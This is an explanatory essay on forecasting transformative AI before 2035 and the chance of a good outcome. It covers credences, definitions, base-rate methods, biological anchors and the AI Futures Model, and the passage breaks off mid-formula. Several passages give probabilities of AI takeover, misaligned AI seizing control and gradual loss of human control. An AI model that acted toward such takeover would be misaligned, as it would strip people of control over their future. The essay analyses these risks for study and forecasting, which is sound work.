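# Estimating the probability of transformative AI before 2035, and of a good outcome if it comes

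## What the two probabilities mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Researchers, forecasters and AI companies disagree about when it will arrive and how humanity will fare if it does. They can state much of this disagreement as two probabilities, the probability that transformative AI arrives before 2035 and the probability that the outcome is good given that it arrives.

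Published estimates differ widely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gave 2038 as his median year (the year by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not). In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Some of this gap is real disagreement about AI. But the two forecasts also concern different events, rest on different assumptions and were made eight months apart, so any comparison must first account for these differences.

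### Giving a probability to something that happens once

A figure such as a 40% chance of transformative AI before 2035 is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The 50% for a coin toss can be based on a long record of tosses, but transformative AI will arrive once or never, so the 40% cannot be a frequency. In betting terms, someone with a credence of 40% considers 40 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if transformative AI arrives before 2035 and nothing otherwise. This is equivalent to odds of 3 to 2 against.

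Betting also explains why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone puts arrival at 60% and non-arrival at 50%, and so pays 60 cents for the ticket on arrival and 50 cents for a ticket on non-arrival. Exactly one of the tickets will pay, so this person has spent $1.10 to receive $1 and loses ten cents whatever happens to AI. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this argument in the 1920s and 1930s. A person whose credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, is safe from guaranteed losses of this kind. But coherence still permits very different credences. Someone who puts arrival at 1% and non-arrival at 99% is coherent, and so is someone who swaps the two figures, so we need evidence to choose between them.

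Real bets measure these credences badly, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and what a dollar will buy after an economic upheaval of this size is unknown. The ticket is best treated as a thought experiment in which the dollar keeps its value and someone is alive to pay it.

The last digit of either probability means little. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), published a set of such estimates in 2023. He advised readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days.

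### Conditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. It is written P(A | B), read as "the probability of A given B", and equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. The chance of a good outcome given transformative AI is a conditional probability, so it covers only futures in which the technology comes.

Conditions easily go missing when people quote forecasts. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its standing panel of AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work humans do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Supposing that happens, the median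 forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore sounds like an even chance and is not one. Multiplying the two answers gives 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%, by 2050, and 0.8 × 0.25, or about 20%, by 2039. The real even-odds year falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (These products are approximate, because the median of one answer times the median of another need not match what the median expert would have said directly.)

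Some forecasts also depend on conditions that are easy to miss. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, meaning that companies and governments do not choose to develop AI more slowly than they could. Anyone who thinks a slowdown fairly likely has to lower these figures before using them as unconditional predictions. Such conditions can change an estimate considerably. In 2023, Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15%, taking into account the efforts he expected people to make to prevent it. He thought it would be more like 50% with no such efforts, although he doubted that "no effort" described a fully coherent possibility.

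### Which AI counts

Ord places the threshold for transformative AI at the point of dramatic, civilisation-wide change, because events are likely to disrupt any plan that comes to fruition after it. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, *or* that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, *or* that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. His own forecast, however, is for AI that is powerful enough to take over *and* is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. AI could meet the "or" definition earlier, since any one of its conditions is enough. Ord kept the "and" definition, and the 2038 median, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July.

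AGI is the more common term and an even looser one. METR's *AGI*, a short comparison of definitions by an organisation that measures AI capabilities, goes back to a 1997 definition covering systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. A popular modern definition requires more than 90% of roles to be automatable. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a similar one: AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's stricter definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also be sold commercially and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

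The AI Futures Project uses a series of increasingly demanding milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The test for Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly the same, in that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The highest milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company could reach any of these milestones without releasing the AI, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI does not count until customers can buy it.

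Of the three thresholds people quote most, "over 90% of roles automatable" would probably be reached first, if "roles" means knowledge work. A system that beats top experts at virtually everything can also do most ordinary jobs, but it may be possible to do those jobs and still be worse than the best people in each field. The "and" form of Ord's threshold would probably be reached last, because it requires technological progress to have actually doubled, which takes laboratories and factories as well as intelligence. The "or" form could be reached before either of the other two thresholds, because an AI with extreme skill in a few dangerous areas might be able to seize control while still failing at many office jobs.

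This order could change for two reasons. If "roles" includes nursing and plumbing, meeting the 90% standard would require capable robots and happen much later. Ord also argues in the interview with Wiblin that even a superintelligence might not be ready for senior jobs. He compares it to an exceptionally bright graduate who has never lived through a business cycle or learned a firm's culture, and he estimates that it would take from six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. On that view, an AI could reason better than every expert and still be unable to run a law firm. Whether it would then be "better than top experts at all cognitive tasks" depends on whether running a law firm counts as a cognitive task.

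People disagree about how much time will separate the thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects little delay in *Quickly, There's No Time*, because a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher can use it to build better AI. If he is right, the choice of definition hardly affects the probability of arrival before 2035. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* contains two reasons to expect a longer wait: limits on training data make it easier to improve within the human range than to go beyond it, and an AI with very uneven skills can beat experts in a contest long before it has all the abilities that genius requires.

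The terms are still useful. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud, even though they will never agree on the step at which they entered it. The concept is least useful when AI is near the threshold, and this is already a problem, since an article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing frontier AI should count as AGI. Survey answers also change with the wording of the question.

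### Capability, effects and the deadline

AI may be able to do a job years before it actually does it. Ord lists forecasting "could" instead of "will" among the common mistakes in this field. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until some AI has a given capability from the time until it affects the physical world, humans are out of the loop in AI research, human decisions can no longer change the course of events, AIs are visibly in charge, and everyone is dead.

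Alexander's estimates show how much the probability can depend on whether the question is about what AI can do or what it has done. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027 at 25%, and separately estimates how long AI would then take to spread through half of all knowledge work. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten combined the two estimates and got a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, that AI will replace half of knowledge work positions by 2030.

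AI could have large effects before AGI arrives, however. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to place AI in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their impact on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% probability to levels 9 and 10 combined, compared with the roughly 20% their other answers imply for AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that some of the panel expect changes on the scale of agriculture without a system that meets the Institute's demanding definition of AGI.

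"Before 2035" ends on 31 December 2034, so "by the end of 2035" adds a full year. In March 2026, Ord thought transformative AI had about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. If his probability rises in a straight line from there to his 2038 median, it grows by about four percentage points a year. That gives around 35% for arrival before 2035 and around 40% for arrival by the end of 2035. The extra year makes little difference for someone who expects the decisive events in 2027.

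### What counts as a good outcome

Estimating the probability of a good outcome requires a standard for "good". A modest standard is the absence of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A much more demanding standard is a near-best future, one that achieves most of what a future could. Many possible futures meet only the modest standard.

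Christiano's 2023 estimates separate the probability that most people die from the probability of a bad future. He put the probability of AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, at 22%. He put the probability that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20%. Of that 20%, 11 points came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars and terrorism. In the other takeover scenarios, most people survive for at least those ten years but no longer control the world. People could also lose control without a violent seizure of power; Mowshowitz expects them to gradually lose the ability to change course.

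Christiano's broadest category was that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI. He gave it 46%, made up of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths from other causes, and 15 for other kinds of ruin such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. A month earlier Alexander had listed Christiano at 10–20% in a table of leading figures' estimates of doom, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). Christiano need not have changed his mind in between. His 15% for takeover by AI that humans build fits that range, as does his 20% for most people dying. A "probability of doom" without a definition could refer to any of these events. (All of these numbers are also old. By November 2026, Mowshowitz reports, Christiano considered AI takeover possible within 6–12 months and was calling for a pause.)

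Subtracting the probability of doom from 100% gives only the probability of avoiding doom, as the forecaster defines it, and not the probability of a good outcome. Christiano's figures leave 80%, 78% or 54%, depending on which bad event is subtracted. Even 54% is too high for most meanings of "good". A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* gave the example of a dictatorship that AI keeps stable, with one immortal person holding all political power. Things are clearly not going well in that world, but whether it is irreversibly bad depends on that person's psychology. The 54% also includes futures that are merely mediocre.

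### Early arrival and arrival at any time

The chance of a good outcome may depend on when transformative AI comes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that it does arrive at some point, with a 60% chance of coming before 2035 and a 40% chance of coming later. Suppose also that the chance of a good outcome is 50% if it comes before 2035 and 70% if it comes later.

| Arrival | Probability, given that it arrives | Chance of a good outcome | Product |
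|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 2035 or later | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| At any time | 100% | | 58% |

The overall figure is an average of the two chances, weighted by how likely each period is. Mathematicians call this the law of total probability:

P(good | arrival) = P(early | arrival) × P(good | early) + P(late | arrival) × P(good | late)

Here the chance of a good outcome is 58% given arrival at any time and 50% given arrival before 2035. Readers can't work out the second figure from the first, because many different pairs of chances for early and late arrival average to 58%. The average also changes when only the timing estimate does. If new evidence raises the share of early arrival from 60% to 90%, the overall chance of a good outcome falls to 0.45 + 0.07, or 52%, although nobody has learned anything about the safety of AI in either period.

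*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that Forethought describes as rough, gives some reason to think that the two chances differ. It compares worlds in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought expects takeover to be less likely in the later scenarios, because more people will have worked on the problem, society will know more, and AI will probably improve more slowly once it automates its own development. The main counterargument is that today's AI may be unusually safe, because it learns from human writing and so acquires a deep understanding of human values.

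A good outcome requires more than avoiding takeover. Forethought estimates that, if humans keep control, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 55–90% more than in the 2045 one. Early arrival carries a greater risk that a handful of people end up with most of the power, while late arrival gives authoritarian governments more influence. Waiting could therefore keep improving the odds of avoiding takeover but, after a certain point, worsen the odds of a near-best future.

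Even if a good outcome is more likely when AI arrives late, deliberately delaying AI would not necessarily make a good outcome as likely. Part of Forethought's case is that if AI is hard to improve, it will both arrive late and advance slowly afterwards. A treaty that held back easily improved AI until 2036 would give people more time for research and preparation, but the AI would still be easy to improve once the treaty lapsed. In the invented example, such a treaty might raise the chance of a good outcome above 50%, but not to 70%.

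## Estimates from base rates and reference classes

One way to estimate either probability is to look at how similar things have gone in the past, before considering how AI works. Forecasters call the set of similar cases a reference class, and the frequency of an event within it a base rate. The base rate serves as a prior, a starting estimate that they raise or lower as they consider more specific evidence.

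Base rates are hard to use for the arrival of transformative AI because there are no past successes to count. The field of AI dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and by the end of 2026 researchers will have worked for 70 years without building transformative AI, which gives a base rate of 0%. Every invention has a base rate of zero until someone makes it, so a sensible method has to give some chance to things that have never happened.

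### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out such a method, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AI, it assumes that every year has the same chance of success, q, and that nobody knows what q is. At the outset, Laplace treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given q, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Averaging this over all the possible values of q gives

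P(n failures) = ∫₀¹ (1 − q)ⁿ dq = 1 / (n + 1)

By the same reasoning, the probability of n + m failures is 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing this by the probability of n failures, 1 / (n + 1), gives the chance that the next m years all fail, given that n years already have. That chance is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1), so the chance of success within those m years is m / (n + m + 1). For a single year it is 1 / (n + 2), the usual form of the rule. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, and then taking the ordinary success rate, gives the same answer.

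There are eight years from 2027 to 2034, so after 70 failures the rule gives 8/79, or about 10%, for success before 2035.

The rule gives absurd answers for the early years. It implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of AI research and a 91% chance within ten years. The answer also depends on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to more than 99%.

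### Choosing the chance of success in the first year

Tom Davidson's report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in March 2021, keeps Laplace's method but lets the analyst choose p, the chance of success in the first year. Choosing 1/300 is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, and a lower p means more imaginary failures. Each real year without success adds another failure, so after n such years, the chance of success in the next one is 1 / (1/p + n).

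To get the chance over several years, multiply the chances that each of them fails. The first is (1/p + n − 1) / (1/p + n), the second is (1/p + n) / (1/p + n + 1), and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and subtracting what remains from 1 leaves

P(success within m years | n failures) = m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. The table shows the formula's results for the years 2027 to 2034, counting failures first from 1956 and then from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable.

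| Chance in the first year (p) | Chance in the first 100 years | Success in 2027–2034, counting from 1956 | Success in 2027–2034, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99% | 10% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

With a 1956 start, no choice of p gives more than about 10%, because 70 failures sharply lower an optimistic starting estimate. A pessimistic estimate changes little, for example from 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence against building it soon, and that a very low estimate has to come from expecting, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

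So the choice of p matters a great deal, and any particular value is hard to defend. Davidson compares AGI with several kinds of past achievement and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central figure. One class is ambitious technology that a scientific field has explicitly set out to build. He lists 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out the fields that failed. His optimistic figure from this class is 1/50, and his conservative one, which tries to allow for the missing failures, is 1/300. Inventions that transformed work and society are much rarer, which suggests a p below 1/130. Mathematicians solve about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. That class has the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building a machine that can do every kind of mental work.

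The reference-class problem is that any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the event itself does not determine which class to use. Davidson considers his own arguments for p only suggestive.

A commenter on a LessWrong post explaining the method, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, went further and argued that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. It is hard to have an opinion about the chance of building AGI in 1957. But p can also be read as a claim about a longer period, since a p of 1/300 means a 25% chance in the first century of research and an even chance in 299 years. People can at least argue about those figures. Fixing the chance for a whole century also removes the problem with months and years, though it doesn't show whether 25% is right.

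The analyst must also decide how much each failure should lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of someone who starts at 1/100. If they began with one imaginary success and 99 imaginary failures, 100 real failures lower the estimate to 1/200. If they began with ten imaginary successes and 990 imaginary failures, the same 100 failures lower it only to 1/110, because they are a smaller share of all the cases. Davidson prefers a value between half an imaginary success and one, and the choice within that range makes little difference when the starting probability is low.

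### Counting effort instead of years

Thousands of people working on AI for a year probably make more progress toward AGI than a few dozen would. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1% increase in the total AI research ever done as one trial. He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI will take, and it could be many times what people have done so far.

By this count, a fast-growing field has more trials each year. Davidson put the growth of AI research at about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, so a year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. With p at 1/300, the 70 past years become about 179 and the eight future years about 20. The chance of success in 2027–2034 then rises from 2.1% to about 4%, if AI research keeps growing at this rate. The chance rises by less than a factor of two and a half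 because the number of past failures also increases.

His third version counts each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. In 2021 he expected computing to become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and spending on the largest training run to rise from about $4.6 million to somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. That packs a large number of trials into a few years. He also gave half the weight in this version to a late starting date, which removes most of the past failures. (Compute-based models go further and estimate how much computing power AGI would need.)

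Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 were 4% when counting years, 8% when counting research and 15% when counting computing power. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. To combine the three versions, he gave each a starting weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the versions' weights, with larger reductions for those that had given AGI by 2020 a higher probability. The combined estimate was 8% by the end of 2036 (1% at the low end and 18% at the high end) and 20% by 2100.

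These figures deliberately leave out most of what people know about AI. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly reports on the amount of research and computing power, and on whether AGI exists yet. He asks what that person should believe. They would count the years from 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, however much AI improved during them. Leaving out evidence about AI could also make the estimate too high. Davidson noted that the state of AI in 2021 might have justified ruling out AGI for the next five years. Updated to today, the method gives a probability of a few percent that AGI arrives before 2035, so anyone who puts it at 35% or more is relying mainly on evidence about AI itself.

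### The burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, written when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky defends a probability of more than 10% by 2036, and about 50% by 2060, for AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Many people feel that such a dramatic claim needs extraordinary evidence, and Karnofsky examines what could justify this reaction. He suggests that when a claim seems too wild, there is usually a simple comparison that makes it look unlikely. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain why this startup differs from the vast majority.

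One such comparison is with other centuries. Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, but humanity's past and future may span 100,000 centuries, and only one can be the most important. He answers that ours is plainly unusual, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and the first programmable computers are less than a century old. If humanity is likely to found a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, each of them has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. Karnofsky admits that this is still about 100 times lower than his own figure, so the argument only reduces the burden of proof. Davidson's results reduce it much further, because his estimate of 8% by 2036 is close to the 10% that Karnofsky was defending.

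The argument from economic growth against transformative AI arriving soon is harder to answer. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than 200 years, whereas Karnofsky thinks the AI he describes could imply growth of 100% a year or more. If such a change were near, growth should already be speeding up, but in the most developed economies it was stagnating when he wrote. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable view and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that such AI will arrive by 2036 or earlier.

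Karnofsky replies that 200 years is a short period. Over thousands of years, growth has mostly accelerated, and the steady growth of the last two centuries could be a pause. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* extrapolates from the longer record and projects that growth will become explosive between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky warns against relying heavily on this projection. Another Open Philanthropy report he cites found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

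The two sides use different reference classes, the industrial era and the whole of economic history, and neither gives much support to arrival before 2035. Roodman's dates are all later than that. For the industrial era, Laplace's rule with 200 years of failure gives 8/209, or just under 4%, and any lower starting chance gives less. The growth argument applies directly if transformative AI is defined as AI that has already doubled the rate of technological progress. It applies less strongly if the definition is AI that outperforms top experts, because a company could build that while the economy was still growing at 3%.

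Karnofsky's argument rebuts the view that transformative AI is as unlikely as a lottery win. Evidence of ordinary strength can raise a prior of a few percent to a substantial probability, but not a prior of one in a million.

### Base rates for catastrophe

Estimating the outcome this way is even harder, because humanity has never gone extinct or met a superhuman AI. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Zach Freitas-Groff, collects what he calls rough reference classes of events that the arrival of such an AI might resemble. For each class, he calculates several estimates of the chance of human extinction within 50 years.

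| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

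The averages differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and the estimates within a class can differ even more. In the first class, about half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. If AI is to us as humans were to those animals, the risk is 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape is about 6%. Averaged over about 450 species of primate, it is 0.1%. All three figures are based on the same extinctions and differ only in which animals count as "far more capable".

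No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior, as it did for the arrival of AGI. Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record. If the record consists of nine broad categories of threatening invention, the rule gives a 5% chance of extinction from the next one. Counting individual inventions, of which there are about 80, gives 0.6%. Surviving all nine categories is also weak evidence of safety. Humanity would have had a 1% chance of doing so even if each category had carried a 40% risk of extinction, and no one could observe a record that included human extinction.

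An estimate based on the reference class of products depends on which failures count as comparable. Manufacturers eventually recall more than half of all car models for some defect, but Freitas-Groff's best guess is that a defect has about a 1 in 27 million chance of killing a given car's owner. The recall figure would be relevant if any serious flaw in a superhuman AI were fatal to everyone. The data on harm from AI are even weaker. No more than a few dozen recorded incidents involved deaths, and none of the statistical distributions he tried fits them. Extrapolating from such cases to the death of eight billion people is close to guesswork.

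The choice of average also changes the estimate. Across all the reference classes, Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean for the probability of extinction is about 4%, and his geometric mean, which gives less weight to the few high estimates, is about 0.03%.

He also estimates how much of the resources now available to humans a superhuman AI would control, using comparisons such as the share of land that humans use and the share of assets that governments and companies hold. These averages are much higher than those for extinction, at 16–26%. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human control, to lie between his extinction and control figures. This is a loose bound, because most of the control figures are shares and not probabilities. Certainty that an AI will control 20% of the world's resources is very different from a 20% chance that it will control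 all of them. AI control of resources could also leave people better off, so even a reliable figure for it would not give the probability of a good outcome.

Critics call this kind of exchange "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a conclusion depends on. Of his classes, only the large animals that humans wiped out suggest a probability of extinction well above one half. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the comparison is a good one. Comparing AI to a new species assumes that it will pursue its own ends and compete with people for resources, while comparing it to a car assumes that its makers can recall it. People who disagree about the risk are arguing over these assumptions, so they need evidence about how AI systems behave to choose between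 the classes.

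## Models of computing power and research speed

Other estimates are based on how companies build AI, which base rates leave out. These models estimate how much computing power a transformative system would need, when somebody could pay for it, and how much AI will speed up its own development. In 2020 the best-known model of this kind implied a probability of about 15% for transformative AI before 2035. By August 2026 its successors gave a probability above 50% that AI would be doing nearly all AI research before 2035, as long as nobody slows its development.

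### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft of her biological anchors report in September 2020. She asked when an AI project could first afford to train a transformative model, a single model whose many copies would together amount to transformative AI. Training is the trial and error through which a model learns, and researchers measure it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

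Nobody knew how many FLOP a transformative model would take. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and looked for ways to estimate the computation that goes into making a brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) sets out her six estimates, which she called anchors, and the weight she gave to each.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
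| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-like network on tasks lasting up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
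| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.

Cotra gives most of the weight to the three horizon anchors. To improve a network, developers have to find out whether a small change makes it better or worse. The horizon is the amount of experience this takes. If the task is labelling a photograph, they know at once, but if it is running a research project, they may have to wait months. With a horizon 1,000 times longer, training takes roughly 1,000 times more compute. Cotra considered the length of the horizon her largest uncertainty. Karnofsky explains that it depends largely on whether long tasks can be split into short ones. A model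 that has learned to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay one sentence at a time, without ever practising on essays. If scientific research can be split up in the same way, the short horizon is the right one.

The second half of the model estimates how much computation developers can afford. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together these trends multiply what a project can afford by about 2.5 each year (1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41), or by ten every two and a half years. The long-horizon anchor therefore becomes affordable only about 13 years after the short-horizon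 one, although it requires 100,000 times as much computation.

Combining the two halves gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 17% by 2036, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Strictly, these are the probabilities that somebody could afford to train it. Cotra thought they were too high for the near future, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the distant future, when researchers would probably have found other ways to develop it. When she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were still "very much in flux".

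Some critics doubted that trial and error could ever teach a machine everything that humans learn, however much computation it had. Others thought the model too cautious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that such an elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, chiefly the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He also pointed to Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, which came mainly from one study of image classifiers that found the necessary computation halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because she thought a transformative model would be harder to optimise for. Her estimate for this input, on which she said she had spent the least time, turned out to be her most damaging error.

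Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's critique concerned assumptions the report did not make. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him, but he valued the method for the limits it puts on timelines (*“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*).

### Adding feedback

A large gap in Cotra's model is that AI never helps to build better AI. Davidson filled it in 2023 with a model that keeps her anchors but lets AI gradually take over research on algorithms and chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median year from 2053 to 2043. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds a loop in which AI makes the economy grow and growth pays for more investment in AI. With its median settings, it predicts AGI in 2034.

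Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in 2020 that everyone should derive their timelines from variations on Cotra's framework, changing the inputs they disagreed with. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is one such variation. Like Cotra's framework, it estimates how much computation a milestone requires, but it bases the estimate on the performance of existing AI systems rather than on the brain.

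The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. If a company learns to train an equally good AI system with a tenth of the computation, its software efficiency has risen tenfold. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. Faster coding allows more experiments, but with diminishing returns, because experiments also need computing power and quadrupling the number of coders only about doubles what they achieve.

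How much a company learns from its experiments depends on research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and interpreting the results. By default the model assumes that a researcher in the top 0.1% gets about four times as much out of each experiment as a typical colleague. AI's taste also improves with effective compute. Taste multiplied by the rate of experiments gives research effort, R, and software efficiency, S, then grows according to

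dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R / S^β. If β is 0.5, research effort must double with every fourfold gain in efficiency to keep growth at the same rate. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more of the research and so improves software further.

In this cycle, the Automated Coder replaces a company's programmers, and then the Superhuman AI Researcher replaces its researchers. After that, the speed of progress depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips. With the settings of Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, this happened in 38% of simulations in December 2025. In his median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the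 one before if taste were the only thing improving. The August 2026 version makes very fast acceleration less likely, because it accounts for the time companies need to train a new model before they benefit from better software.

### Three routes to the Automated Coder

To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters must estimate how much effective compute it requires. They originally used time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This method requires guessing how long the horizon must be for an AI to replace a programmer. Kokotajlo cut his guess from three years to one in early 2026, after a new Claude model impressed him. The forecasters also expect each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, since AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of any length, but nobody knows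 how much easier. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this one input can move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods. One extrapolates revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. At the current pace of 15 points a year, revenue would keep growing tenfold annually, but the forecasters expect growth to slow soon and put its present rate at five- to sevenfold a year. They must also guess how much a company would be earning when it reached the milestone. Revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

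The forecasters give the most weight to the other method, which extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up human work. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three and the rest of the model is the same. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they admit they may have steered toward their existing views.

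### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help at all, so the simple version of this method extrapolates uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides. It assumes that this extra grows exponentially. If it doubles every D months, then going from today's uplift U to the uplift A of an Automated Coder takes

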